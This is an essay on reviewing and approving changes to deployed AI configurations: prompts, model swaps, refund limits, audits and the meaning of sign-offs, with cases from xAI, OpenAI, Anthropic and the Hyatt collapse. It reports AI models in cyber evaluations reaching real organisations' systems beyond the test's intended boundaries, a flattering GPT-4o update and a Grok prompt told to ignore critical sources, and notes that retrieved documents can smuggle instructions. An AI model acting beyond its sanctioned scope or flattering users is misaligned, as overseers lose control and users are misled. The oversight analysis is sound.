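The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses a broader test. It applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose risks existing safeguards do not cover. Examples include significant new features for an existing model and incremental updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability. OpenAI has to measure those gains to know they are unexpectedly large, so it has to do some testing before it can classify an update.

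According to an earlier statement by OpenAI, its Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on a model's capabilities and makes recommendations, its leadership makes the final decision, and its board oversees that decision. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023) reported that the board can hold back a model the leadership has judged safe. In another statement, OpenAI promised that its leadership would brief a board committee on safety evaluations for "major model releases". If the leadership also decides which releases are major, the board may never hear about a release it would have wanted to stop.

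These frameworks address severe harms, and most changes to a deployed product risk much smaller ones. For example, Anthropic's length limits for Claude Code made the assistant slightly worse at programming but gave no reason to suspect a dangerous new capability. A company could follow its framework fully without having an expert review a change like that.

### Did GPT-4 Turbo need approval?

In 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft jointly ran a deployment safety board to review new OpenAI models before release. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, has testified that Sam Altman, the chief executive, told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the board. Earlier press accounts identify the model as GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and faster successor to GPT-4 that OpenAI was preparing that year.

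Murati gave this evidence under oath, in a video deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether Altman had been telling the truth. *Sam Altman vs Elon Musk* (Ratnam, 2026) reports that she had checked with Jason Kwon, then general counsel, and that his account did not match Altman's.

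According to Murati, Altman said the lawyers considered a review unnecessary. He may have misunderstood them or, as she believes, misled her. She also testified that he told different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. OpenAI has defended him more broadly. After an outside law firm investigated his brief dismissal in November 2023, the company said the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety.

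An earlier disagreement concerned the same kind of approval. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* recounts that in the winter of 2022 Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also did not tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval.

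It is odd that the lawyers' view should have settled the matter, even if everyone at OpenAI had agreed about what the lawyers said. A lawyer can say whether the company's rules or its contract with Microsoft require a review of a successor to GPT-4, but it is a technical question whether that successor behaves differently enough to need one. A company that asks only its lawyers may release a model without a technical review that it needed. Companies could avoid some of these disputes by naming the person who grants exemptions and requiring that person's decision in writing.

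### The bank's three edits

The European test begins with the system's purpose. An assistant that explains fees and pays refunds is probably not high-risk, although one that assessed customers' creditworthiness would be. So none of the three edits is a substantial modification, and none gives the assistant a new purpose that would make it high-risk. The test therefore doesn't require the bank to examine what the edits do.

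If the assistant were high-risk, the bank would have to look at each edit:

- **Monday's shorter answers.** The purpose stays the same, so the question is whether the line affects compliance, which includes accuracy. CERRE suggests that guidelines should look at revised prompts that "unlock new capabilities", and this line unlocks none. Someone using that description would probably call the edit routine. Someone who knew about the experiments on brevity would want to measure accuracy before deciding.
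- **Wednesday's refund limit.** The edit takes claims between $50 and $500 away from human staff. CERRE lists changes to human oversight among those that may alter a system's risks, so this edit has the strongest claim to be substantial, even though it is a change to one number.
- **Friday's new model.** The answer depends on the original assessment. If the bank described upgrades to the vendor's model there and said how it would test them, the switch may count as foreseen. If it did not, and the new model is noticeably less accurate, the change may be substantial.

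The American bank guidance covers none of the three edits, so the bank decides whether to review them. Two of them alter a generative AI system, and the agencies excluded generative AI. The third raises a fixed limit in ordinary software, and the agencies also excluded rule-based software that involves no statistical, economic or financial theory.

Wednesday's edit could still affect a covered model. Suppose the bank flags suspicious refund claims with a conventional statistical model that its engineers built using claims of up to $50. Under the new limit, the model would have to process claims up to ten times as large. When a bank extends a model beyond its original use, the Federal Reserve recommends considering further analysis and reviewing the existing controls. The engineer who edits the refund limit may not know that the fraud model exists, and he couldn't learn of it from the one-line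 diff.

The two tests also rank the edits differently from how most people would at first. Under the hypothetical version of the European test, the change to the refund limit is the edit most likely to need a new assessment, even though it sounds like an administrative detail. The model switch might not need one, because somebody had planned for it, even though it sounds like the biggest change of the week.

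### Pre-approved changes and gradual drift

An organisation that changes its prompts every day can't convene experts for each edit. One solution is to approve a class of changes in advance, as the FDA does. The experts consider the class once, without a same-day deadline, and choose the tests before anyone has a result to defend. The bank might pre-approve rewordings of the system prompt that don't change the instructions on refunds, stolen cards or investment advice, provided the assistant's score on the 300-question suite falls by no more than one percentage point. Experts would then have more time for changes like Wednesday's.

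CERRE supports keeping routine updates out of the EU's substantial modification rules, because providers might otherwise avoid improving their systems. Its members, including Apple and Microsoft, would benefit from this, and several of them gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared. But the argument holds for small companies too, because some teams will leave a misleading sentence in place if correcting it takes a month of paperwork.

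Small losses add up. Suppose the assistant answers 95% of the suite correctly and the bank compares each edit with the version just before it. Ten edits that each cause a one-point loss would all pass, and the score would fall to 85%. If the bank instead compared each edit with the version its experts last reviewed, the second edit would fail. In Liu's experiments with components of an AI agent, separate effects mostly did add up, which suggests that such a decline is a realistic worry. A one-point loss is only three questions out of 300, and random variation in the answers can easily hide it.

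The FDA has a rule of this kind for one common route to market, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the older device has a change plan, the manufacturer must compare its new device with the version the FDA authorised, as it was before any changes under the plan. An updated version can serve as the reference only after it has been through a later submission.

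A fixed baseline for each system will not catch every problem, because a change to one system can harm another. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system rates patients' surgical risk. A second uses the rating to advise on anaesthetic, and a third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm after surgery. The maker of the first system updates it under a plan declared in advance, and its ratings become more accurate for elderly patients. The ratings now mean something slightly different, so the alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed the alarm system. The update probably counts as routine under the EU test when judged on its own.

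The panel that examined the 737 MAX criticised aviation's rules on similar grounds. It found that the process for certifying changes to an existing aircraft did not adequately address cumulative effects or the way systems work together, and it recommended evaluating every change from the perspective of the whole aircraft. That would be a lot of work for a company that edits a prompt daily. CERRE suggests a less demanding approach, in which regulators could periodically reassess whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification, though it notes that this too would add to compliance costs. The bank could do the same by having experts review the whole configuration every three months, or sooner if its score falls two points below that of the last reviewed version.

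Someone still has to decide whether an edit belongs to a pre-approved class, and that person will often be the edit's author. The bank can automate part of this decision by keeping tool permissions and refund limits in a separate file and having its software send every edit of that file to someone who knows about fraud. Such a rule would have caught Wednesday's edit, and a similar rule for the model's name would have caught Friday's. No such rule would flag "Keep answers short", which sits among the other wording in the prompt and looks like a harmless rewording. For edits like that, the bank has to rely on its test questions and on a team member who knows enough to be suspicious.

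## Recording, authorising and checking a configuration change

A team member who knows enough to be suspicious can help only if she sees the edit before it goes live and the assistant then runs with the settings the bank approved. Either condition can fail, because an engineer may change the prompt without telling anyone or forget to switch on a filter. Organisations had these problems long before language models, and many of the standard remedies require no knowledge of AI.

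NIST publishes the best-known list of them. Its Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls, or safeguards, which it wrote for US federal agencies and which many companies also use. One group of controls deals with configuration. For the bank's assistant, they come down to seven steps:

| Step | What somebody has to know | What the step achieves without that knowledge |
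|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Which parts affect the assistant's behaviour | A recorded version to return to |
| Change record | Why the author wants the edit | The name, the time and the exact edit |
| Impact analysis | How the edit may alter behaviour | A conversation with the teams that depend on the edited part |
| Authorisation | Whether the likely effects are acceptable | Nobody can change the assistant alone |
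| Testing | Which questions might expose a fault | Detection of faults that the existing suite covers |
| Release | Which measurements to watch | Fewer customers affected at first |
| Audit | How to find out what is running | Discovery of edits that nobody approved |

### What the controls ask for

The bank can compare an edit with its baseline only if the baseline covers the part that the edit changes. In a draft outline that adapts the catalogue to AI, NIST (2026) warns that AI systems may have parts that an ordinary baseline leaves out. It says organisations should include the model's settings, the software it runs on and the data pipeline. Choosing which parts to record takes technical knowledge, but an engineer who has never worked on the assistant could restore the recorded version.

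CSF Tools' *CM-3* reproduces the control that covers change records. Under it, an organisation decides which types of change to control, reviews each proposal, documents its decision and keeps the records for a period it chooses. The record is useful even if the approver didn't understand the change. If refunds jump at the weekend, the bank can look up who raised the limit on Wednesday. The record can't identify that person if five engineers share one account, and NIST's draft suggests unique identities even for automated services.

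Impact analysis assumes the most knowledge. According to Open Security Architecture, which hosts a copy of the control, the analyst reads security plans and design documents to understand how the existing safeguards work and how the change might affect them. This could work well for Wednesday's refund limit, because good design documents would show which other systems receive refund claims and so lead the analyst to the bank's fraud model.

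The analyst cannot learn from a design document how the instruction "Keep answers short" will affect a language model. NIST's draft acknowledges that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a model's behaviour, and it extends the analysis to cover that behaviour. But it offers no method for predicting the effect, so the analyst would have to run tests.

The draft also covers only predictive AI, such as software that forecasts equipment failures or ranks job applicants. It adapts the controls for baselines and impact analysis but only lists change control and access restrictions as candidates. NIST plans separate volumes for generative AI, which would include the bank's assistant, and for AI agents. It had hoped to issue the first drafts for public comment by mid-2026. The January outline is still the latest draft on the project page, which NIST renamed *SP 800-53 Control Overlays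 for Super Intelligence Systems* on 20 October 2026 because of an executive order on terminology.

Authorisation needs access restrictions to back it up. If every engineer at the bank can edit the live prompt, an approval rule depends on all of them remembering it. *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change* describes a stricter arrangement, in which software enforces the restrictions and logs each time it does so. The log helps an organisation discover unauthorised changes afterwards.

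The strictest version is dual authorisation, where the system blocks a change from going live until two people have authorised it. The second person must check that the text about to go live matches what the approver agreed to, which requires little more than careful reading. Like any separation of duties, dual authorisation protects the bank better against a careless or dishonest employee than against mistakes made through ignorance.

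NIST's catalogue comes with starting sets of controls for systems of low, moderate and high impact. According to myctrl.tools, all three sets include impact analysis and basic access restrictions, but only the high-impact set includes a separate environment for testing changes and automatic enforcement with logs. None of them includes dual authorisation, so an organisation has to choose to add it.

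### Two changes to Grok's prompt

In February 2025, an xAI employee added an instruction to Grok's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Users could read the prompt at the time, and several posted the line on X. According to Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said the employee had thought the change would help and had not asked anyone for confirmation. xAI removed the line as soon as users pointed it out.

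At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed Grok's prompt again, and the chatbot began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects. This time, xAI said that the change had circumvented its review process for prompt changes. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that the company reversed the change.

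According to xAI, neither change went through a review. Members of the public saw the problem with the February line from its wording alone, and the bank's product manager would probably have seen it too. If xAI's release software had rejected any prompt that lacked a second person's approval, an approver with no knowledge of language models could have stopped the February change.

This conclusion depends on the company's version of events. VentureBeat noted that xAI did not name anyone, describe the edit precisely or explain how it got past the company's checks. A company has an interest in blaming a single employee. If someone senior had asked for the May change, a second approval might have been easy to get.

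xAI announced three remedies in May. It would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub and invite comments on every change, add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review, and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. Only the extra checks could have prevented the incident, and the statement gives no details of them. The other two would help xAI notice a bad prompt sooner. After the February incident, Babuschkin had said that "the system is working as it should", since users had spotted the line. But the company had evidently not closed the gap, because less than three months later somebody could still change the prompt without a review.

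Public review can catch a line that looks wrong to an ordinary reader, but only after the line has gone live and if the company publishes it. After Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, xAI partly blamed an instruction about not being afraid to offend people. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison pointed out that this text was missing from the history of the published prompts. He wrote that xAI was updating the public copy by hand and should automate the updates.

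Even an up-to-date copy may be incomplete. The prompts on xAI's GitHub page are mostly written in Jinja, a template language that lets software fill in blanks or omit passages when the program runs, so readers may see something different from what the model receives. Anthropic also publishes prompts, but it left out the descriptions of various tools available to the model, according to Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025). The institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that six of the eight developers it examined published no system prompts for their leading systems, so outsiders had no text in which to spot even a line like the February one.

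### Changes that escape the record

Access restrictions apply to people who edit the configuration through the bank's own systems, but they do not prevent a vendor from silently updating a hosted model. The bank can reduce this risk by requesting a dated version, such as OpenAI's gpt-4.1-nano-2025-04-14, where the vendor offers one. The date identifies the model the bank requested, but the bank still has to trust the vendor about the systems that serve it. The bank also cannot use that version indefinitely. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives October 2026 as the model's shutdown date.

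A vendor's safety measures can also change a customer's system. OpenAI told the institute that it can quickly roll back model deployments worldwide and restrict functions such as tool use. In 2025 it rolled back a GPT-4o update that had made the model overly flattering. If a vendor's restriction stopped the bank's assistant from calling its refund tool one night, the bank's own change record would have no entry for it.

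To look for changes made by the vendor, the bank can send the assistant the same 50 questions every night and record the score. If the score falls from 47 to 38 on a night when nobody at the bank edited anything, the bank has good reason to suspect the vendor. Anyone can notice a drop that large, but a change from 47 to 45 could easily be chance.

Changes to documents are easier to overlook. The assistant looks up fees in a retrieval store, a searchable collection from which software copies relevant passages into the model's input. When someone in the fees department uploads a new schedule, customers may get different answers within minutes, as intended. The uploader probably thinks of the upload as filing. But if the old schedule is still there, the assistant may quote either one. A document can also contain a sentence that the model treats as an instruction.

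Sending every new document to a prompt reviewer would be excessive. The fees department knows better than any AI specialist whether the fee schedule is right, so it could approve the uploads itself. The bank's software would log who added or removed each file and which documents the assistant used for each answer. When a customer complains about a wrong fee, the bank could find the document it came from.

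Edits to prompts that a team keeps outside its code, in a database or on a settings page, can also go unrecorded. To catch them, the bank could store the approved prompt in its repository and have a program compare it with the live one every hour. Programs usually do this with a hash, a short string calculated from the text that changes if even one character of the text does. A mismatch shows that somebody has edited the prompt, and a reviewer can see this without understanding the edit.

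A complete history may still contain little about why people made their changes or how they checked them. For instance, few of the commit messages in *When the Model Retires* mentioned an evaluation. The bank could require a stated reason and a test result for every edit. Its software can check that the author has filled in both fields, but a knowledgeable reader is needed to notice that a reason such as "improves responses" doesn't explain the change.

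### When the running system differs from the approved one

In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations, which test how well a model can break into computer systems. A prompt told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but some of the machines were connected. In three incidents, Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems. An outside company, Irregular, had provided the test environments. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the two companies had misunderstood each other, and neither knew about the open connection.

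Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four came from evaluations built by the same partner. Other developers had trouble with Irregular's tests too. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that a misconfigured environment had let its models onto the internet, and Semafor counts Meta among the affected companies. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) adds Google, citing the Wall Street Journal. It also reports that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Bloomberg in November that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests, and that he mentioned time pressure.

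Anthropic had agreed to run an isolated test, but the test was connected to the internet. A more knowledgeable reviewer would not have found the fault by reading the prompt, which said there was no access. Somebody had to check the machines, which an engineer could have done before the evaluation started by trying to open an outside website from each one. This check takes seconds and requires no knowledge of language models. Anthropic writes that carefully validating every route to the internet and watching the logs in real time would each have helped reveal the problem sooner.

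A configuration needs to be checked more than once, because the world outside a test can change while the configuration stays the same. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the company's engineers invented a company name for one scenario and, in their initial check, missed an obscure real website with a matching address. Somebody could also register a matching address after the check. Irregular therefore wants to revalidate its evaluations before each run. It also plans to document the setup and agree it with each customer. Semafor reports that Irregular has cut off internet access for the models it tests.

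Logs are a weaker safeguard in hacking tests than they would be at a bank. Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually late in a run. The logs are also full of behaviour that looks like an attack, because the model is supposed to attack something. Irregular normally has 48 to 72 hours to deliver a set of evaluations with thousands of simulations, so its staff can't read all the logs.

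The UK's AI Security Institute had a different kind of incident in the same month. Its models also acted outside the intended boundaries of a test, but the institute had deliberately given them internet access to make the test realistic. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) draws the same distinction between misconfigured and deliberate access. Comparing the approved settings with the running ones would have found nothing wrong at the institute. The doubtful parts were the decision to give the models access and the instructions that went with it. According to OpenAI, the institute had not explicitly told the models how they could use the internet, which is a possible cause of the incident.

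The bank's audit should include both text comparisons and attempts to break the rules. A hash can show whether the live prompt is the approved one, but not whether the card-number filter works, since the filter may be set to "on" in a settings file that the software ignores. An auditor can test the filter by asking the assistant to repeat a made-up card number and checking whether the reply is blocked. The auditor can test the refund limit by submitting a $501 claim in a copy of the system that moves no real money, provided the copy has the same settings as the live service.

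### Emergency changes

If refunds jump on Saturday night and the product manager is away until Monday, somebody at the bank has to act without the usual review, but they should still record the change. An older wording of NIST's control, in Open Security Architecture's *CM-03 Configuration Change Control*, explicitly includes emergency changes. A later wording, in Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3*, includes unscheduled and unauthorised changes. Tarleton State University's *CM-3* applies the control by making the owner of each information system, or someone the owner names, responsible for a change process that should cover emergencies and exceptions.

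The organisation should choose in advance who may act first when something goes wrong. OpenAI says it has designated response leads and on-call staff across several functions, with thresholds for escalating a problem. People in these roles often have to act before they know the cause. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, but did not identify the three incidents until the next day. The UK institute contained its incident within about an hour of detecting it.

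The bank could reasonably base its approval rule on whether a change restricts or extends what the assistant can do. The engineer on call could lower the refund limit, switch off a tool or send customers to human staff without approval. If she is wrong, some customers wait longer. Raising a limit or adding instructions to the prompt would require a second person's approval, even at night, because a mistake can cost money or mislead customers before anyone reviews it.

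Someone other than the engineer should review each emergency change on the next working day. The bank could also make these changes expire after two days unless a reviewer has approved them, so that a hurried fix does not become permanent because it was forgotten. The emergency route must keep the same automatic log as the ordinary one. Otherwise an employee could avoid review by making an edit at night and calling it urgent. If a quarter of the bank's changes are emergencies, either the assistant has serious problems or people are using the emergency route to save time.

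On Saturday night, the engineer does not know which of the week's three edits caused the jump, but she can still put the limit back to $50 and leave the ablations until Monday. Restoring all of last week's configuration would be harder because the vendor may already have withdrawn the old model, and the bank may never have tested the new model with the old prompt. If refunds are still too high with the lower limit, she can switch off the refund tool and leave the claims for human staff.

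## What a signature asserts and when it is a rubber stamp

The bank's head of customer service wants to know why refunds jumped, and she sees that the product manager signed off on all three of last week's edits. When asked whether she checked them, the product manager says she read each edit, agreed with the reason for it and saw that the automated tests had passed. She assumed the engineers understood the rest. The engineers say they took her approval to mean that someone on the business side had thought about the money.

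Nobody has lied. The bank's software has one button, labelled "Approve", and people press it to say at least four different things:

| What the approver means | What she has to know for it to be true |
|---|---|
| I checked this | Enough to tell a sound change from a faulty one |
| Everyone followed the process | Which steps the bank requires and whether somebody carried them out |
| I accept the risk | What could go wrong, how likely it is and what it would cost |
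| I will answer for it | Nothing about the change itself |

An approver can honestly say one of these without the others. A director who has never opened a prompt can accept a risk if she has the authority to take it and someone gives her a fair estimate of it. On Wednesday, the product manager had the authority but no estimate. She may have thought she was accepting slightly higher fraud losses, when the weekly loss could have risen from $500 to $25,000. Answering for a change requires no knowledge, because it is a promise about what the approver will do if things go wrong.

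An approval causes problems when the person who gives it and the person who relies on it understand it differently. The product manager meant that the process looked complete and the reason for the change was good. The engineers thought her approval meant she had checked the refund limit, and she thought their passing tests covered everything she hadn't checked. Each had reason to think the other had checked the limit, but nobody had.

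Adding signatures can let more faulty changes through. If a reviewer knows she is the only one checking, she might find half of them. The bank then adds two more reviewers, and all three skim because they expect the others to check, so each finds only 15%. Even if their misses are independent, together they miss 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 61%, compared with 50% for the single reviewer. These percentages are invented, and three reviewers who stayed careful would miss only 12.5%, so the result depends on what each signer believes the others are doing.

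### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On the evening of 17 July 1981, two walkways fell into the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, where there were between 1,500 and 2,000 people, many of them for a dance. The Missouri Court of Appeals' *Duncan v. Missouri Bd. for Architects, Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors* (1988) reports 114 dead and at least 186 injured, while NIST's *Walkway Collapse Kansas City Missouri 1981* (2011) reports 113 dead. NIST, then called the National Bureau of Standards, investigated and concluded that the connections between the walkways and their supporting rods were most probably too weak for the load.

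One walkway was at the fourth floor and the other directly below it at the second. In the original design, six long steel rods hung from the roof. Each rod passed through a hollow steel beam under each walkway, and a nut beneath the beam held the beam up. The steel fabricator, Havens Steel Company, proposed replacing each long rod with two shorter ones, one running from the roof to the fourth-floor beam and the other from that beam to the second floor.

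Call the weight of one walkway at one rod *P*. With a long rod, the nut under the fourth-floor beam supports *P*, because the second-floor walkway hangs from the same rod on its own nut further down. With two rods, the second-floor walkway hangs from the fourth-floor beam, so the upper nut has to support both walkways:

load on the fourth-floor connection = *P* + *P* = 2*P*

The pull on the upper rod is 2*P* in both designs, so someone who considered only whether the rods could carry the walkways would have seen no difference.

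Marshall, Pfrang and colleagues (1982) inspected the site, tested parts in a laboratory and analysed the loads for *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse*. Bernhardt (2016) summarises their results in *Hyatt Regency Skywalk Collapse Remembered*. The building code required the altered connection to carry 40.7 kips (a kip is 1,000 pounds of force), but it failed at 18.6 in tests. The code would have required the long-rod design to carry about half as much as the altered connection, and that design fell short too. But it would probably have held that evening, when the altered connection failed with fewer than 10 people on the upper walkway and fewer than 60 on the lower.

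The structural engineering firm G.C.E. was responsible for the design. Its president, Jack Gillum, put his professional seal on the structural drawings, and its project engineer, Daniel Duncan, ran the work. Several people at G.C.E. and elsewhere had a chance to catch the problem, but most had reason to think somebody else had done the calculation.

Duncan testified that he had meant Havens to design the connections. Engineers there often left this to the fabricator and signalled it in how they drew the connection. But Duncan's final drawings showed this connection as if it were finished and left out loads that were on his preliminary sketches. Havens had engineers who could have designed it, but assumed that Duncan already had. It passed its own half-finished drawings to an outside firm, which made the same assumption. Rechtien (2014), in *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited*, concludes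 that neither side designed the connection, though either could have, because the drawings were ambiguous.

WJE, an engineering firm that investigated the collapse, writes that the switch to two rods was first approved informally, over the phone, and that nobody analysed or tested the change. According to Bernhardt, the approval was conditional. G.C.E. asked Havens to submit a formal change request, which would have led to a final review, but Havens never sent one. The person who approved the change by phone could therefore have expected a later review, even though Havens might have considered the matter settled.

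Havens' detailed drawings then went for review to G.C.E., where a technician checked sizes and materials. G.C.E.'s policy called for a more thorough check of connections whose failure could bring down the structure, such as the two-rod connection, but neither Duncan nor Gillum carried it out. When the architects asked about that connection, Duncan told them it was safe. The court upheld a finding that this was misconduct, since he had not done the calculations and so did not know whether it was safe.

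Gillum sealed the key structural drawing without reviewing it or making sure anyone else had. He later argued that customary practice entitled him to rely on the fabricator for the connections. The court held that under Missouri law his seal made him responsible for the whole engineering project, including connections, "whether he in fact designs them himself or not". It upheld the revocation of both engineers' licences and of the firm's certificate. It also treated Gillum's refusal to accept responsibility as misconduct in itself.

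So Missouri had already settled that an engineer who sealed drawings would answer for everything. It was fair to hold Gillum to that, because he ran the firm and could have ordered a proper review. The rule may also make other engineers more careful, because they know what they could lose. But the seal gave everyone who relied on the drawings the impression of a check that nobody had made, and the engineer's legal responsibility took effect only after the collapse.

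At the hotel, an engineer who drew the forces on the fourth-floor beam would have seen the load double, and could have compared the new load with the beam's strength before anyone cut a rod. An approver at the bank cannot calculate the effect of "Keep answers short" in this way, so if she says "I checked this", she has to mean that she examined measurements of the assistant's behaviour.

### Is approval without understanding worthless?

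Duncan at least had the training to do the calculation. The bank's product manager has no such training for two of her three edits, and it is tempting to conclude that her approvals are worth nothing. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. The purpose of requiring approval is to make it less likely that a harmful change goes live.
2. Approval achieves this only if the approver is more likely to refuse a harmful change than a sound one.
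3. She can be more likely to refuse harmful changes only if she can tell them from sound ones.
4. An approver who does not understand a change cannot tell whether it is harmful.
5. So her approval does not make harm less likely, and it is worthless as a safeguard.

If the first four steps are true, it follows that she would have approved the change whether or not it was sound, which makes her approval a rubber stamp in the strict sense.

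The argument fails if "understand" in step 4 means being able to predict what a change will do to the system's behaviour. By that standard, Anthropic's engineers did not understand their own length limits for Claude Code, and nobody fully understands any prompt, so every approval of a prompt would be worthless, including a specialist's. But a specialist who can't predict what Monday's line will do still makes harm less likely if she asks for the right test.

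Step 4 is much more believable if understanding means knowing what to ask for and how to read the answer. But how much of this knowledge people have varies by person and by change. The product manager, for example, would have spotted Grok's instruction to ignore sources critical of Elon Musk and Donald Trump. The argument is strongest against an approver who knows nothing relevant to the change and asks nothing about it.

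Defenders of the product manager's approval could also point out that review can help even if the reviewer never rejects a change. An engineer who expects a colleague to read his edit will probably reread it himself, write a clearer description and run a test he might have skipped. Step 2 leaves out this benefit, which doesn't require the product manager to understand the edit, as long as the engineer thinks she might understand it.

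This is a real effect in some teams, I would guess, but it is fragile.

Authors soon learn what an approver lets through. If the product manager approves 40 edits in a row, each within a minute of receiving it, nobody will take extra care over the 41st because she will review it. Expecting a check can also make people less careful. Duncan left the connection to the fabricator partly because he counted on someone else to design it, and an engineer who believes the approver will catch his mistakes may check his work less carefully.

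An approver who doesn't know how language models work can still ask what the author measured, which answers got worse, and what happens when a customer is wrong about something. If the author can't answer, the approver has found a gap, even without knowing how to fill it. This weakens step 4, because an approver who starts out ignorant may learn enough from the answers to refuse to sign.

In the Hyatt case, the technician who reviewed Havens' drawings asked such a question, about the strength of the steel in the rods, and the project manager answered from memory. It was a good question because, according to Bernhardt, the rods on the drawings were of weaker steel than the designers had intended. Under the engineering standard of the time they could carry 20.9 kips, and the building code required 40.7. The weaker steel did not cause the collapse, but someone who had gone back to the calculations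 to answer the technician might also have noticed the problem with the connection. The question came up again when part of the lobby roof failed during construction and G.C.E. checked the roof's design, but again nobody followed it up.

The technician either could not tell whether an answer had been worked out or recalled from memory, or lacked the authority to insist that it be worked out. The product manager will have the same difficulty if an engineer tells her "we tested it and it's fine". She will do better to ask to see the results than to ask whether they are good. With a list of the 12 questions that the new model got wrong and the old one got right, she can at least judge which would matter to customers, a subject she knows more about than the engineer does.

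Finally, an approver can check the process. She can confirm that someone ran the evaluation suite on the exact configuration that will go live, that a person from the fraud team has seen the refund limit, and that the old configuration is ready to restore. If changes without these safeguards are harmful more often than changes with them, she can reduce harm by refusing them. Contrary to step 3, she doesn't have to tell harmful changes from sound ones to do this. She may also have good reason to rely on a colleague's understanding, provided she can say what that reason is.

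A process check would have been enough at the Hyatt, where a clerk with no engineering training could have seen that the formal change request had never arrived and that the file contained no calculation for the new connection. But the clerk would have needed the authority to stop the work, on a project where construction often ran ahead of the finished design. A process check also can't find a fault that the required reviews and tests miss. Anthropic's caching bug passed every review and test the company had, so an approver who confirmed each of them would have approved it in good faith.

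The replies show that the product manager's approval still has a good deal of value, but she still didn't check the change. The bank could replace its single button with a choice of statements. For Friday's new model, an engineer might sign "I compared the old and new models on 300 questions and read every answer that got worse". The product manager might sign "I know that the new model is worse at explaining overdraft fees, and I accept this until the next release". Dishonest or careless people could still pick a false statement. But if nobody picks the statement about checking, the bank knows before the release that nobody has checked the change.

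### What an approval rate shows

A manager who suspects rubber-stamping will probably start by counting refusals. The largest count comes from Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which analysed over a million technology changes that financial firms made in 2019. It collected figures from 23 firms in wholesale finance, retail finance and insurance, studied the full logs of four more, and ran questionnaires and workshops. The changes were to IT systems in general, so the results apply to AI only by analogy.

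Change advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none all year. About 68,000 major changes led to 2,600 incidents, a rate of 3.8%, compared with 1.6% for changes of all kinds. The FCA wrote that this raised questions about the boards' effectiveness and suggested that many might be doing a "flight control" job, which presumably means keeping changes from conflicting with one another without judging whether each is sound.

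These numbers look bad for the boards, but a high approval rate is what a good reviewer would produce as well, because most changes are sound. Take 2,000 proposed changes, of which 5%, or 100, are faulty. A fairly good reviewer catches half of the faulty ones and wrongly rejects 5% of the 1,900 sound ones. She therefore rejects 50 + 95 = 145 changes and approves 1,855. The table compares her with three others:

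| Reviewer | Approves | Faulty changes among those approved |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 2,000 (100%) | 100 (5%) |
| Rejects 145 at random | 1,855 (92.75%) | About 93 (5%) |
| Catches half the faults, rejects 5% of sound changes | 1,855 (92.75%) | 50 (2.7%) |
| Makes no mistakes | 1,900 (95%) | 0 |

The fairly good reviewer and the one who rejects at random have the same approval rate, but only the fairly good reviewer reduces the share of live changes that are faulty, by nearly half. The perfect reviewer approves more changes than either of them. If a manager told her to reject more, she would only be turning down sound work.

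The two reviewers with the same rate differ in the changes they rejected. About a third of hers were faulty (50 of 145), compared with 5% of his. The bank could measure this by running rejected changes in a copy of the system and counting how many fail. This takes some effort, because a rejected change never causes an incident that would show whether the rejection was right.

The FCA's figures are compatible with boards that do useful work. If 7% of the major changes that reached the boards would have caused an incident, and the boards were as good as the fairly good reviewer, they would have approved about 92%, and 3.8% of the approved changes would have gone wrong. If only 3.8% of the proposals were faulty and the boards rejected 8% at random, the results would look the same. We cannot tell from the approval and incident rates which of these happened.

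Firms call a change major when they consider it high in risk or impact, so major changes should fail more often, and the gap between 3.8% and 1.6% does not show that the boards failed. Participants in the FCA's workshops blamed the complexity of major changes and the difficulty of splitting them up. Emergency changes, which get quicker approval, caused a new incident 1.5% of the time, but the FCA points out that an incident was often already open when the emergency change went in, so firms may not have recorded a second one. The 1.5% figure is therefore weak evidence that the missing scrutiny made no difference.

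The boards that rejected nothing are harder to defend. The 23 firms made almost 3,000 major changes each on average, and a board that sees close to that many in a year will almost certainly see some bad ones. But a board can keep out bad changes without recording a rejection. A team may withdraw a doubtful change because it expects a refusal, or the board may send a change back for repair and approve it later.

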